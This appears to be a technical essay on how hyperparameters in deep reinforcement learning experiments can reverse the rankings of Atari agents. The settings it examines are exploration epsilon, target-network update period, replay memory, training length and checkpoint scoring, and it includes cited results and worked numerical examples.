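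The simplest precaution is to give every agent the same evaluation epsilon. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) does this for the agents it compares directly with Rainbow, using Rainbow's value of 0.001. Measuring the effect of epsilon would require no new training, because Castro and colleagues released the trained networks from five runs of four agents on 60 games. Anyone could load these networks and play test games at several values of epsilon.

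### Agents for which epsilon means something else

The original Rainbow has no epsilon schedule, because its noisy layers do the exploring. In an ordinary layer each weight is a single learned number. In a noisy layer it is

weight = μ + σ × ξ

where ξ is a random number that the program redraws regularly, and the network learns both μ and σ. The random part changes the estimated values, which sometimes changes the action with the highest value. If training reduces σ, the agent explores less, without anyone having set a decay length. The experimenter still has to choose the starting size of σ and whether to leave the noise on in test games.

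Epsilon-greedy exploration chooses random actions equally often everywhere in the game, and each time it is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a promising one. Noise in the weights instead tends to change the agent's choice when two actions have similar estimated values, and rarely does so when one action's estimate is much higher.

Giving DQN and the original Rainbow the same epsilon does not give them the same amount of exploration. If both have an epsilon of 0.01, Rainbow explores through its noisy layers as well as through epsilon-greedy actions, which are DQN's only method. If both have a final epsilon of 0, DQN stops exploring deliberately once the decay ends, while Rainbow's noisy layers can keep it exploring. Dopamine avoids the problem by removing the noisy layers, but this means comparing a different version of Rainbow. An alternative would be to let each agent keep its own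 method and count how often it departs from the action it would choose without any randomness, which would at least measure both agents' exploration in the same way.

The same epsilon can affect two epsilon-greedy agents differently. Sarsa(λ)'s learning target depends on epsilon because the next action in that target may be random, whereas Q-learning's target does not depend on epsilon. A higher epsilon therefore lowers Sarsa(λ)'s estimates for positions where a random move would be fatal, and the agent learns to avoid them. PPO does not use epsilon-greedy exploration, because it samples actions from the probabilities it has learned.

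### Recent tests of decay schedules

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the exact exploration schedule an important hyperparameter. Recent experiments that vary the schedule are small and do not establish how important it is.

Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained DQN to balance a pole on a cart, with a maximum score of 500. They compared five schedules for decaying epsilon: exponential, linear, logarithmic, inverse and a wave that shrinks over time. The inverse schedule had the highest average reward, which they took as a sign that epsilon should fall quickly. But the logarithmic schedule, one of the weaker ones, falls much faster at first than the exponential one. They concluded that the best schedule depends heavily on the task, though they tested only one.

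Perkins and colleagues also compared prioritised replay with uniform replay. Prioritised replay scored about 100 points higher with the linear, logarithmic and wave-shaped schedules, but about 100 points lower with the best exponential schedule. With the inverse schedule it did very badly, while uniform replay reached nearly 300. The better method appeared to depend on the schedule, but these reversals could easily be chance, because Perkins and colleagues say that results differed substantially from run to run and they report no averages over a stated number of seeds.

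The second experiment has better statistics but a narrower range of schedules. Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained DQN to divide transmission power among the users of a simulated network. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.05 over 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of a run of 50,000 steps. Average rewards at the end of training, with standard deviations across seeds:

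| Share of training spent on decay | Three users | Five users |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 195.1 ± 19.1 | 303.5 ± 54.0 |
| 98% | 195.8 ± 18.3 | 278.3 ± 62.0 |
| 95% | 195.2 ± 19.6 | 287.3 ± 58.8 |
| 90% | 196.2 ± 18.5 | 293.6 ± 61.6 |

The schedule made no detectable difference with three users and 64 possible actions (p = 0.96). Iradukunda and colleagues report a significant effect with five users and 1,024 actions (p = 0.002), which they attribute to the need to explore a larger set of actions for longer.

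The table gives little support to that explanation. The slowest decay scored highest, but the next slowest scored lowest. With the five seeds stated for the table, the gap between those two is about 0.7 standard errors. A p-value of 0.002 is hard to reconcile with that gap unless the test treated episodes from the same run as independent, which they are not.

The task is also an unusual one for studying exploration because, as the paper notes, the agent's actions do not affect the network's next state. In an Atari game, an agent that explores too little may never see the later levels, but here it meets the same range of situations whatever it does.

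### What a test of decay alone would need

A search found no experiment in which epsilon decay alone clearly reverses the ranking of two algorithms. The pole-balancing study comes closest. In Dopamine's *Seaquest* comparison, several other settings changed along with the decay length.

A convincing test would take two algorithms that both use epsilon-greedy exploration, such as C51 and IQN, and run each with two decay lengths, keeping everything else the same, including the warm-up and the final epsilon. Both decay lengths should be ones that researchers might use, because a decay so long that both agents still act mostly at random would make their scores converge regardless of the algorithm. The scores should come from test games with one evaluation epsilon, since otherwise the slower schedule could lower a score by leaving more random actions in the final games.

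The number of runs would be the main obstacle. Suppose that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 20% of the average score, and that one algorithm leads by 10% under the short decay and trails by 10% under the long one. For each gap to equal two standard errors, each of the four combinations of algorithm and decay would need 32 runs, or 128 runs per game in total. At five days per run of 200 million frames, these would take 640 days on one graphics processor. On Atari 100k, where Agarwal and colleagues needed three to five hours per run, 128 runs would take 16 to 27 days.

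## Replay memory and target-network updates

An agent's exploration settings affect which transitions it collects, and its target-network period and replay settings affect how it learns from them. The target-network period is the time between refreshes of the frozen copy of the network that supplies the learning targets. The replay settings are the memory size, the amount of experience the agent collects before learning, the batch size, the number of updates per agent step and the rule for choosing transitions.

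### Moving targets and stale targets

A small example shows why DQN freezes its targets. Suppose the memory holds a single transition, from situation s to situation s′, and there is no reward now or later, so the correct value of both situations is 0. The network has one weight, w, and estimates the value of s as w and of s′ as 2w. With γ at 0.99, the target for s is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w.

If w starts above 0, each update raises w towards the target but also raises the target by nearly twice as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its starting value.

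Now suppose the program freezes the target and refreshes it every 25 updates. Between refreshes, w almost reaches a fixed number. It still grows from one refresh to the next, but much more slowly than without the frozen copy, and after 100 updates it is only about 13 times its starting value.

The estimates grow because the memory has no transition that starts from s′, so nothing corrects the estimate there. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, produced a similar situation in *Space Invaders* by throwing away a random half of the agent's transitions. DQN diverged despite its target network. (They had also switched to a squared-error loss, because the loss that many DQN programs use limits the size of each update.)

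Freezing the target for too long slows learning. In a corridor where the only reward comes after ten moves, with an update horizon of 1 and all values starting at 0, the agent can learn only that the last move is good during the first period. It cannot learn that the previous move is good until a refresh copies the new value into the target network. The first move therefore gets its value in the tenth period at the earliest, however many updates each period contains. A neural network can spread the information faster because it generalises between similar screens, but it still has to wait for refreshes.

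### Counting refreshes

Dopamine's default period is 8,000 agent steps, or 32,000 frames. For DQN's published settings, Castro and colleagues use 10,000 agent steps. All of these agents update once every four steps, so in a run of 50 million steps:

| Period | Refreshes | Updates between refreshes | Play between refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 agent steps | 6,250 | 2,000 | 9 minutes |
| 10,000 agent steps | 5,000 | 2,500 | 11 minutes |
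| 10,000 updates | 1,250 | 10,000 | 44 minutes |

The last row is there because the target-network update period in the 2015 DQN paper is ambiguous in practice. The paper gives the period as 10,000 parameter updates, which would be 40,000 agent steps. Castro and colleagues treat the 10,000 as agent steps, as do Wang and Ueda, who give the original period as 2,500 updates. Someone who reimplements DQN from the paper's own list of settings will therefore refresh the target network a quarter as often as someone who uses Dopamine's file for the published settings.

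The unit also affects how different the published and default settings appear. Going from 10,000 to 8,000 agent steps shortens the period by only a fifth, whereas going from 10,000 updates to 8,000 agent steps shortens it by four fifths.

On Atari 100k, even the default target-update period is long. An agent with Dopamine's default Rainbow settings starts learning after 20,000 steps, so only ten periods fit into the remaining 80,000. In the corridor, ten periods with an update horizon of 3 would carry information about a reward back 30 steps, or two seconds of Atari play.

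### Six algorithms at three periods

The best direct evidence on whether the target-network update period can change a ranking comes from mountain car, a small simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car loses a point for each step, so a score of −150 means that it took 150 steps to escape. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose this task because agents train on it quickly enough to allow 100 runs per setting.

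They put six algorithms into the same DQN-style agent, all with an update horizon of 20. The algorithms differ mainly in how much they rely on the target network:

- Sarsa and Q-learning add up 20 real rewards and then add one estimated value at the end.
- Tree Backup also uses estimates along the way. At each of the 20 steps, it includes the estimated values of the actions that the agent did not take. With three possible actions, a single target draws on 41 estimates.
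- Retrace uses estimates at every step too, and limits how much weight it gives to stored actions.
- Q(σ) mixes Sarsa and Tree Backup. One version mixes them equally throughout. The other, decaying σ, starts as Sarsa and gradually turns into Tree Backup.

The table gives the average score over all 500 episodes of training, for three target-network periods in agent steps:

| Algorithm | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Drop from 500 to 2,000 |
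|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying σ | −148.5 | −157.0 | −178.5 | 30.0 |
| Q-learning | −151.8 | −153.8 | −160.6 | 8.8 |
| Sarsa | −158.6 | −157.1 | −166.8 | 8.2 |
| Q(σ), equal mix | −164.3 | −196.8 | −257.8 | 93.5 |
| Retrace | −193.1 | −235.8 | −310.7 | 117.6 |
| Tree Backup | −193.7 | −243.2 | −338.6 | 144.9 |

The top three algorithms, ranked by average, change order as the period lengthens. Decaying σ comes first with a period of 500 and third with a period of 2,000. The bottom three keep their order but fall much further behind. Tree Backup trails Q-learning by 42 points at the shortest period and by 178 at the longest.

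The change in which algorithm ranks first is less certain than 100 runs might suggest. At a period of 500, decaying σ leads Sarsa by a solid 3.7 standard errors but Q-learning by only 1.2, which could easily be luck. At a period of 2,000, it trails Sarsa by only 1.7 standard errors. The change in the gap is better established than either ranking, since decaying σ loses about 21 points relative to both Q-learning and Sarsa between the shortest and longest periods, or nearly three standard errors.

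Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton had predicted that an algorithm that takes more of its target from the frozen network would lose more performance when that network is out of date. The three algorithms that rely on it most throughout training did lose the most. A shared update period of 2,000 would therefore handicap Tree Backup but barely affect Q-learning.

### Periods that are too short

The shortest period worked best on mountain car in that experiment, but longer periods have worked better in others. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained DQN for 20,000 steps on artificial tasks with eight states and eight actions. With a period of 80, results varied greatly between runs, and the researchers were surprised that larger networks did not do well. With a period of 800, scores improved, results varied less and the larger networks did well. They tried each setting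 only three times, but a researcher who had kept the first period might have concluded that small networks were better for these tasks.

Wang and Ueda's algorithm, C-DQN, tolerates much shorter update periods than DQN. For each transition, it computes one error using the target from the frozen network and another using the target from the current network, then minimises the larger. A refresh makes the two networks identical, and therefore the two errors, so it cannot suddenly increase the loss, as it can in DQN.

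When the target network is refreshed every 2,000 updates, as is usual for Rainbow, C-DQN and DQN perform about equally well in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. Wang and Ueda found that in many Atari games they could shorten C-DQN's refresh period to 200 updates, or even 20, without instability. At short periods in *Space Invaders* and *H.E.R.O.*, C-DQN generally scored higher than DQN, whose training was sometimes unstable. A comparison in *Space Invaders* could therefore show a near tie or a win for C-DQN, depending on the refresh period used for both agents.

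The best target-network update period also depends on how often the agent learns. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, trained DQN on mountain car with periods from 8 to 1,024 agent steps. Scores were worse at both ends of the range. The best period was 256 steps with one update per step and 128 with four, although the results with one update per step were too noisy to identify a clear best period. These periods correspond to 256 and 512 updates respectively, so the order reverses when the period is counted in updates.

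### A theory of the best period

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, explain why both extremes fail. While the target network is frozen, the agent has a well-defined problem to solve. For each situation and action, it has to find the average of the reward plus γ times the best frozen value of whatever situation comes next. If it found these averages exactly, its largest error would shrink by a factor of γ or better with each refresh. But the agent sees only samples of what can happen, so it gets close to the averages without reaching them. Leaving out one term that also shrinks with K, the result is

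error after a period ≤ γ · (error before it) + c / √K

where K is the number of updates in the period and c depends on how noisy the samples are.

The choice of K trades off variance against bias. When K is small, a lot of noise remains in every new set of targets, so variance is high. When K is large, most of the noise averages out, but fewer refreshes fit into the same amount of training, so the bias from the agent's initial error lasts longer.

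Some invented numbers make the trade-off visible. Let γ be 0.9, c be 1 and the starting error be 10. The formula then gives these upper limits on the final error:

| Total updates | K always 100 | K always 1,000 | K of 100 for the first 5,000 updates, then 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.75 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With the short period, the error falls quickly to 1 and then stops improving. The long period is worse in short runs but better in long ones, so the better constant period depends on the length of training.

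The last column does at least as well as either constant period in every row. Early in training, the targets are so wrong that precise averages are wasted effort. Later, the remaining error is small, and only precise averages can reduce it further. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the best schedule lengthens the period by a constant factor, roughly γ^(−2/3), at each refresh. Compared with the best constant period, this removes a logarithmic factor from the samples needed to reach a given accuracy. They concede that this gain may look marginal, but their experiments showed a larger benefit.

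The proofs cover tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every situation and action, and assume the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. They also compare upper limits on the error, so a constant period between target-network updates could do as well on a particular task. The experiments used a small grid world and DQN in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with plain gradient descent instead of Adam to stay close to the theory.

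Applying the schedule to Atari would make target-network refreshes much less frequent. With γ at 0.99, the period grows by about 0.7% per refresh. A run that started with Dopamine's 2,000 updates per period would refresh its target network about 560 times instead of 6,250, and the last period would contain around 86,000 updates. The theory does not guarantee that a neural network would learn well under such a schedule.

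### How often an agent reuses a transition

Dopamine's agents store a million transitions and draw batches of 32. Once the memory is full, the average number of times that an agent uses each transition is

average uses = batch size × updates per agent step

With Dopamine's defaults this is 32 × ¼ = 8. Data-Efficient Rainbow updates after every step and therefore uses each transition about 32 times.

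The batch size and the update rate determine how many times, on average, an agent uses each transition. The size of the memory affects only when the agent uses it, because an agent with twice the memory keeps each transition for twice as long but is half as likely to select it for any given batch.

Prioritised replay keeps the same average but distributes the uses unequally. The probability of drawing transition i is

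P(i) = pᵢ^ω / (sum of p^ω over the whole memory)

where p is the size of the error when the agent last learned from the transition, and ω controls how strongly the errors matter. If ω is 0.5, the agent draws a transition with an error of 4 twice as often as one with an error of 1. In Dopamine only Rainbow does this by default. Giving Rainbow and DQN the same batch size and update rate therefore gives them the same amount of replay but not the same selection of experience.

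The minimum history probably matters least in a long run. When the replay memory first fills, after a million steps, Dopamine's default of 20,000 steps makes up 2% of its contents and DQN's published 50,000 makes up 5%. This early experience is also the first to drop out. Paul and Nema waited for 1,024 steps so that the first batches would not consist of closely related transitions, and they warn that an agent that starts badly may never recover.

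### More updates per step

Paul and Nema's main experiment gave DQN 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 updates per step on mountain car, with 30 runs of 250,000 steps for each setting. The average score was worst with one update, rose considerably with two and again with four, and improved little beyond that. Sixteen updates did slightly worse than eight. Average performance settled after about 200,000 steps with one update per step and after about 50,000 with four or more. The runs also varied less when the agent updated more often.

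Paul and Nema suggest four updates when computing power is limited, because 32 require eight times as much computation for a small gain. They scored the agents throughout training, which rewards fast learning. Agents eventually performed well at every update rate.

The comparison also unintentionally varied the number of updates between target-network refreshes, from 128 at the lowest update rate to 4,096 at the highest, because the refresh period stayed at 128 agent steps. Some of the flattening above four updates per step may have come from a period that no longer suited the agent. A separate test varied the period, but only at one and four updates per step.

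Mountain car also has a state of only two numbers, position and speed, so the result may not carry over to Atari. In the study of hyperparameter consistency by Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, frequent updates helped in short Atari runs and hurt in long ones.

### Batch size

A larger batch and more frequent updates both increase the amount of replay, but their effects differ. Paul and Nema compared one update on 32 transitions with four successive updates on eight transitions each. Both process 32 transitions per step, yet the four small updates performed much better, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. After each small update, the agent computes the next one with a slightly better network.

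The best batch size depended on the update rate. With one update per step, the average score kept rising up to a batch size of 1,024, the largest that Paul and Nema tried, but with four updates per step it peaked at 32. An experimenter who tuned the batch size on the agent with one update per step, then used it for both agents, would give the other agent a batch size far from its best.

Smaller batches can improve performance on Atari. In *Small Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro (2023) found that QR-DQN, the forerunner of IQN, scored higher with batches of 8 or 16 than with the usual 32. This is surprising because researchers in other areas of deep learning tend to prefer larger batches. At the usual update rate, an agent with a batch of 8 also needs less computation and uses each transition only twice on average, a quarter as often as with a batch of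 32.

The later consistency study, however, found that a batch size of 4 could be the best choice in one game and the worst in another, so making 8 the new standard would go too far.

### Memory size and the age of the data

Changing the capacity of the replay memory changes two things at once. A larger memory holds more varied experience, but that experience is also older, and much of it comes from a time when the agent played differently. The age of the oldest transition, counted in updates, is the capacity multiplied by the number of updates per agent step:

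| Capacity | Update rate | Age of the oldest transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Every 4 steps | 250,000 updates |
| 10 million | Every 4 steps | 2.5 million updates |
| 10 million | Every 40 steps | 250,000 updates |

An experimenter who moves from the first row to the second cannot tell whether a change in score comes from more data or older data. Moving to the third row keeps the age constant, but only by updating a tenth as often.

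In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) separately varied the replay memory's capacity and the age of its oldest data on Atari games. Rainbow generally improved with a larger memory at a fixed age, and with fresher data at a fixed capacity. When they raised the capacity from one million to ten million transitions, Rainbow's scores rose substantially, while DQN's hardly changed.

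Adding Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, and removing them from Rainbow one at a time, showed that multi-step learning explains why a larger replay memory helps Rainbow but not DQN. DQN benefited from a larger memory once multi-step learning gave it a longer update horizon, and Rainbow stopped benefiting when multi-step learning was removed. Prioritised replay did not have this effect, although one might expect it to be the most useful component for searching a large memory.

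This result is theoretically odd. A multi-step target includes several rewards that the agent earned under an older policy, and the current agent might not have chosen the same actions. The target is therefore a slightly inaccurate estimate of what the current agent would earn, and the error is larger for older data. The textbook remedy is to weight each stored action by how much more or less likely the current agent is to choose it than the older policy was, but Rainbow does not do this.

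On mountain car, Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton found that leaving the correction out can help. With an update horizon of 1, Sarsa averaged −829 with the correction and −309 without it, and both versions of Q(σ) also did better without it. The correction helped only during the first 50 episodes.

They also varied the horizon while keeping the target-network period at 1,000, and this reversed the ranking much more clearly than changing the period had. With a horizon of 1, Q-learning came last of the six algorithms, 36 points behind Retrace. With a horizon of 20, it came first, 82 points ahead of Retrace. Both gaps are more than four standard errors. This makes it more plausible that the unequal horizons in Dopamine's *Seaquest* comparison matter, although these results come from mountain car, a very different task.

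The evidence on capacity from small tasks is less clear. Paul and Nema mention a 2017 study by Zhang and Sutton in which a large memory made several algorithms perform worse. Paul and Nema themselves tested capacities from 500 to 250,000 transitions, and very small memories did worst. With four updates per step, the best capacity was 10,000, and anything from 4,000 upwards worked about as well. With one update per step, the average rose up to a capacity of 20,000 and then fell slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to identify a best value.

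The rule for discarding old data can affect two algorithms differently. Most programs discard the oldest transition first. Wang and Ueda discarded a random one instead, so about 37% of transitions stayed in the memory longer than under the usual rule. With a memory of the normal size, DQN could diverge in *Space Invaders*. With a memory a tenth as large, it did not diverge but gained nothing from the random rule, whereas C-DQN reached a higher score.

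A shared replay setting can therefore help one algorithm and leave another unchanged. Under Dopamine's defaults, C51 has an update horizon of 1 and IQN has one of 3. Suppose C51 is slightly ahead in some game when both use a memory of one million transitions. If they behave as DQN and Rainbow did, a memory of ten million would raise IQN's score and leave C51's about the same, and IQN could take the lead. The agents would have equal memories in both experiments, so the principle of equal settings gives no reason to prefer either result.

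The usual replay memory of one million transitions also favours DQN over Rainbow, whose performance it limits. Later agents inherited this size from DQN, which has an update horizon of 1 and, on the evidence of Fedus and colleagues, would gain little from a larger memory.

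## Training length and the moment of scoring

The best replay and target-network settings depend partly on how long an agent trains. Training length can also determine which of two algorithms scores higher, even when their settings stay the same.

### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the amount of training. Suppose that algorithm A learns quickly but soon stops improving, while algorithm B starts slowly and gets further. After t million frames, A scores 400t/(t + 2) and B scores 1,000t/(t + 40):

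| Frames | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 67 | 10 |
| 10 million | 333 | 200 |
| 40 million | 381 | 500 |
| 200 million | 396 | 833 |

The curves cross at about 23 million frames. A is well ahead after 10 million frames, but B scores twice as high as A after 200 million. Two researchers who trained for these different lengths would disagree about which algorithm is better without either having made a mistake. Running more seeds would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from training length rather than chance.

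Real curves cross too. Machado and colleagues scored DQN and Sarsa(λ), the agent with hand-designed features, at four points in each run. In all five games on which they had tuned Sarsa(λ)'s features and settings, it led after 10 million frames. After 200 million, DQN led in four of the five. Three of these games, with Sarsa(λ)'s score first and DQN's second:

| Game | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
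|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 458, 212 | 583, 687 | 662, 787 | 760, 824 |
| *Freeway* | 28.7, 13.8 | 31.8, 31.7 | 31.9, 32.4 | 31.8, 33.0 |
| *Asterix* | 2,088, 1,733 | 3,411, 3,123 | 3,768, 3,423 | 4,395, 2,867 |

The reversal in *Freeway* is clear, with gaps of about four standard errors at 10 million frames and more than eight at 200 million. In *Space Invaders*, DQN's lead is clear at 50 million frames but not at 200 million, because DQN's five runs varied widely by then.

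Training length can also change whether a modification to a single agent appears to help. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested pruning, which gradually removes the smallest weights from a network during training. Pruning did not improve Data-Efficient Rainbow or DrQ(ε) on Atari 100k, but it produced significant gains when they trained the same agents for 40 million frames. Part of the gain for DrQ(ε) arose because the unpruned agent got worse with long training and the pruned one did not.

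Castro cites the consistency study by Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues as evidence that the ranking of algorithms is highly sensitive to training length. That study mostly ranked hyperparameter values, so it is better evidence that good settings fail to transfer between training lengths.

### The lengths in use

Castro lists five training lengths found in Atari papers. The last column of the table estimates training time from two speeds that Castro and colleagues measured in Dopamine on one graphics processor. DQN ran at 800 frames per second in *Pong*, and IQN ran at 371 in *Asterix*.

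| Frames | Agent steps | Play at the console's speed | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (Atari 100k) | 100,000 | 1.9 hours | 8 to 18 minutes |
| 4 million | 1 million | 19 hours | 1.4 to 3 hours |
| 40 million | 10 million | 7.7 days | 14 to 30 hours |
| 100 million | 25 million | 19 days | 1.4 to 3.1 days |
| 200 million | 50 million | 39 days | 2.9 to 6.2 days |

Castro thinks training length is chosen mostly based on how much computing it requires, and somewhat arbitrarily. At five days per run, five runs on each of 57 games take about 1,400 days on one processor. Runs of 40 million frames would reduce the total to about 285 days.

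Short runs save less time than one would expect from the table. In the consistency study, Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed two to four hours for a run of 100,000 agent steps and one to two days for 40 million frames (10 million agent steps). A hundred times as much experience took only about 12 times as long, partly because agents built for Atari 100k often update the network after every step instead of every fourth.

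### Frames, steps, interactions and hours

Even specialists mix up frames and agent steps. In a footnote complaining about the names of the two standard training lengths, Obando-Ceron and colleagues equate 200 million frames with 500,000 agent actions. Each action spans four frames, so the correct number is 50 million, which matches the 200 iterations of 250,000 agent steps set in Dopamine's configuration files. Anyone who used the footnote's figure would train an agent for 1% of the intended time.

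The consistency study also refers once to its runs of 40 million frames as "40M updates", though at one update per agent step they have 10 million updates. The pruning paper uses "environment interactions" for both agent steps and frames. Its "100k environment interactions" are agent steps, but the "40M environment interactions" later in the same passage are frames. Castro gives the playing time of 200 million frames as around 38 hours, when it is 38 days. These look like mistakes in the writing rather than the experiments, but other researchers copy settings from the text.

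A budget can also be a length of time, which favours algorithms whose updates need little computation. Three days of training cover 207 million frames at one of the two speeds measured in Dopamine and 96 million at the other. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) plots some learning curves against environment interactions and others against wall-clock time. The curves against interactions show the mean of six seeds, while those against time emphasise the best seed, so if two algorithms ranked differently in the two kinds of plot, the unit might not be the reason.

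### Seven algorithms after 100,000 steps

Many papers on Atari 100k compare a new agent with some version of Rainbow because Rainbow did well at 200 million frames. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) argues that these comparisons rest on an untested assumption that the best algorithm in long runs is also the best in short ones.

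Korkmaz trained seven algorithms on Atari 100k: DQN, C51, IQN, QR-DQN (IQN's forerunner) and three versions of DQN with one addition each (double Q-learning, a dueling network or prioritised replay). The table gives human-normalised scores with standard errors. The 20th percentile reflects how an agent performs in its weaker games.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
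| Dueling network | 0.230 ± 0.006 | 0.292 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.004 |
| C51 | 0.094 ± 0.008 | 0.311 ± 0.020 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 ± 0.018 | 0.317 ± 0.020 | 0.034 ± 0.004 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 ± 0.002 | 0.279 ± 0.012 | 0.027 ± 0.004 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 ± 0.004 | 0.217 ± 0.010 | 0.019 ± 0.003 |
| IQN | 0.053 ± 0.006 | 0.205 ± 0.012 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| DQN | 0.048 ± 0.004 | 0.154 ± 0.012 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |

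The dueling network's median score is more than twice that of any other algorithm. Double Q-learning and C51 have slightly higher mean scores, but only by about one standard error, which is no real difference.

Korkmaz plots learning curves for the dueling network, C51, QR-DQN and IQN in training towards 200 million frames, but gives no table of final scores. The last three all learn a distribution of returns. Such agents lead in long runs, but the dueling network has the best median in short ones.

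The ranking of IQN and C51 also reverses between long and short runs. IQN had the higher median in Dabney and colleagues' comparison at 200 million frames, but in Korkmaz's short runs C51 leads IQN by more than four standard errors on both the median and the mean. The two papers used different games and settings, so training length may not be the only cause.

DrQ trains a dueling network on altered screen images. According to Korkmaz, its developers reported an 82% improvement over Data-Efficient Rainbow but never compared DrQ with the plain dueling network. Korkmaz's dueling network scored 11% less than DrQ's original result and 15% more than DrQ did when Agarwal and colleagues reran it. Most of the apparent benefit of the altered images may therefore have come from comparing DrQ with the wrong baseline.

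The choice of hyperparameters weakens the case somewhat. Korkmaz gave all the short-run agents the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, to keep the comparison "fair, direct and transparent", but lists separate settings for the long runs, so the settings changed along with the training length. DrQ itself contains a dueling network, so its developers had chosen these values for an agent much closer to the dueling network than to C51 or IQN. Tuning each algorithm separately for 100,000 steps might shrink the dueling network's lead. Korkmaz has good grounds for saying that a ranking from long runs is a poor guide to choosing baselines for short ones, but weaker grounds for claiming that the dueling network is the better algorithm when data are scarce.

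### A theorem about small and large models

Korkmaz also offers a mathematical explanation, which builds on a 2020 result by Zanette and others. It concerns agents that estimate values by linear function approximation: the agent describes each situation and action by d fixed numbers, called features, and its estimate is a weighted sum of them. Regret is the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes by not playing perfectly from the start. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the best guarantee that holds for every problem of a given kind is

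regret ≈ d√K + √d · I · K

The first term comes from learning the weights and rises with the number of features. The second comes from using features that cannot represent the correct values exactly. The inherent Bellman error, I, measures this misfit, and more data do not reduce it.

Take an invented small model with 25 features and a misfit of 0.1, and a large one with 100 features and a misfit of 0.01:

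| Episodes | Regret of the small model | Regret of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500 | 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |
| 1 million | 25,000 + 500,000 = 525,000 | 100,000 + 100,000 = 200,000 |

The small model does better at first because it has fewer weights to learn. Later, its misfit hurts its performance more than the extra weights hurt the large model's. Korkmaz's theorem generalises this. For a large model with a small misfit, there is a smaller model with a larger misfit whose guarantee is better up to some number of episodes and worse beyond a higher number.

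This makes crossing curves unsurprising, but it explains little about the Atari results. A deep network learns its own features, so neither d nor I stays fixed during training. The theorem also compares worst cases, and a particular game may be far from the worst case. Even in the "low-data" regime, the proof needs at least about d² episodes, which is 10,000 for a model with 100 features. An Atari 100k run could fit that many only if episodes averaged no more than ten agent steps, or two thirds of a second.

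Korkmaz treats agents that learn a distribution as the larger models, and separately argues that they need more data. If two actions have nearly equal average returns, a small error in one of the predicted distributions can put them in the wrong order. C51 fixes the possible returns in advance, and learning a distribution accurately takes more samples when they are not fixed. This fits the order of C51, QR-DQN and IQN in the short runs. But DQN came last, even though it predicts only an average and should have the easiest task.

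### Which part of the curve to report

Even after researchers agree on a training length, they have to reduce each learning curve to a score. Suppose an agent scores 100, 300, 600, 900, 800, 700, 600, 500, 300 and 200 at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, where the program saves and tests the network. A second, steadier agent scores 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500.

| Method of scoring | First agent | Steady agent |
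|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 900 | 500 |
| Final policy | 200 | 500 |
| Average of the last two checkpoints | 250 | 475 |
| Average of the whole curve | 500 | 275 |

The first agent wins by two methods and loses by the other two.

In 2015, DQN's developers reported the score of the best checkpoint for each game. They trained one agent per game for 200 million frames, tested it every 4 million and kept the best-performing of the roughly 50 versions. The published score is that version's average over 30 episodes (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016, *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*).

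Liang and colleagues object that reporting an agent's best checkpoint can hide instability. They trained their own agent 24 times on *Up 'n Down*, and in many of the runs the score rose steadily, then collapsed and never recovered. Most runs at some point scored much higher than the average final score, so reporting the best checkpoint would have concealed the collapses. They conclude that selecting the best weights may have inflated DQN's scores by an unknown amount.

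The highest of 50 noisy test scores is also usually too high, because it is partly due to luck. Machado and colleagues recommend testing the chosen weights again, as was done for the dueling network. A second test removes the luck in the measurement, but it doesn't show what happened to the agent later in training.

Scoring an algorithm by its best checkpoint is defensible if the aim is to produce one good player, since anyone training an agent for use can save its best version. It is less suitable for studying learning, because an algorithm that reaches a score of 900 and then forgets what it learned gets the same result as one that stays at 900.

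Testing only the final policy can show that performance has collapsed by the end of training, but not how quickly the agent learned. An agent could spend the whole training period exploring, play badly throughout and still do well in the final test.

The area under the learning curve, which is proportional to the average score over all of training, rewards fast learning. It can also reward an agent whose score later collapses. In *Centipede*, Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN was steadier at a much lower level. Machado and colleagues note that Sarsa(λ) still looks much better by area.

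"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends scoring an agent by its average over the last episodes of training, and uses the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. These scores show how fast the agent learns and whether its performance suffers a lasting collapse, without separate test games. A brief dip just before one of the four points can still make an agent look worse than it was.

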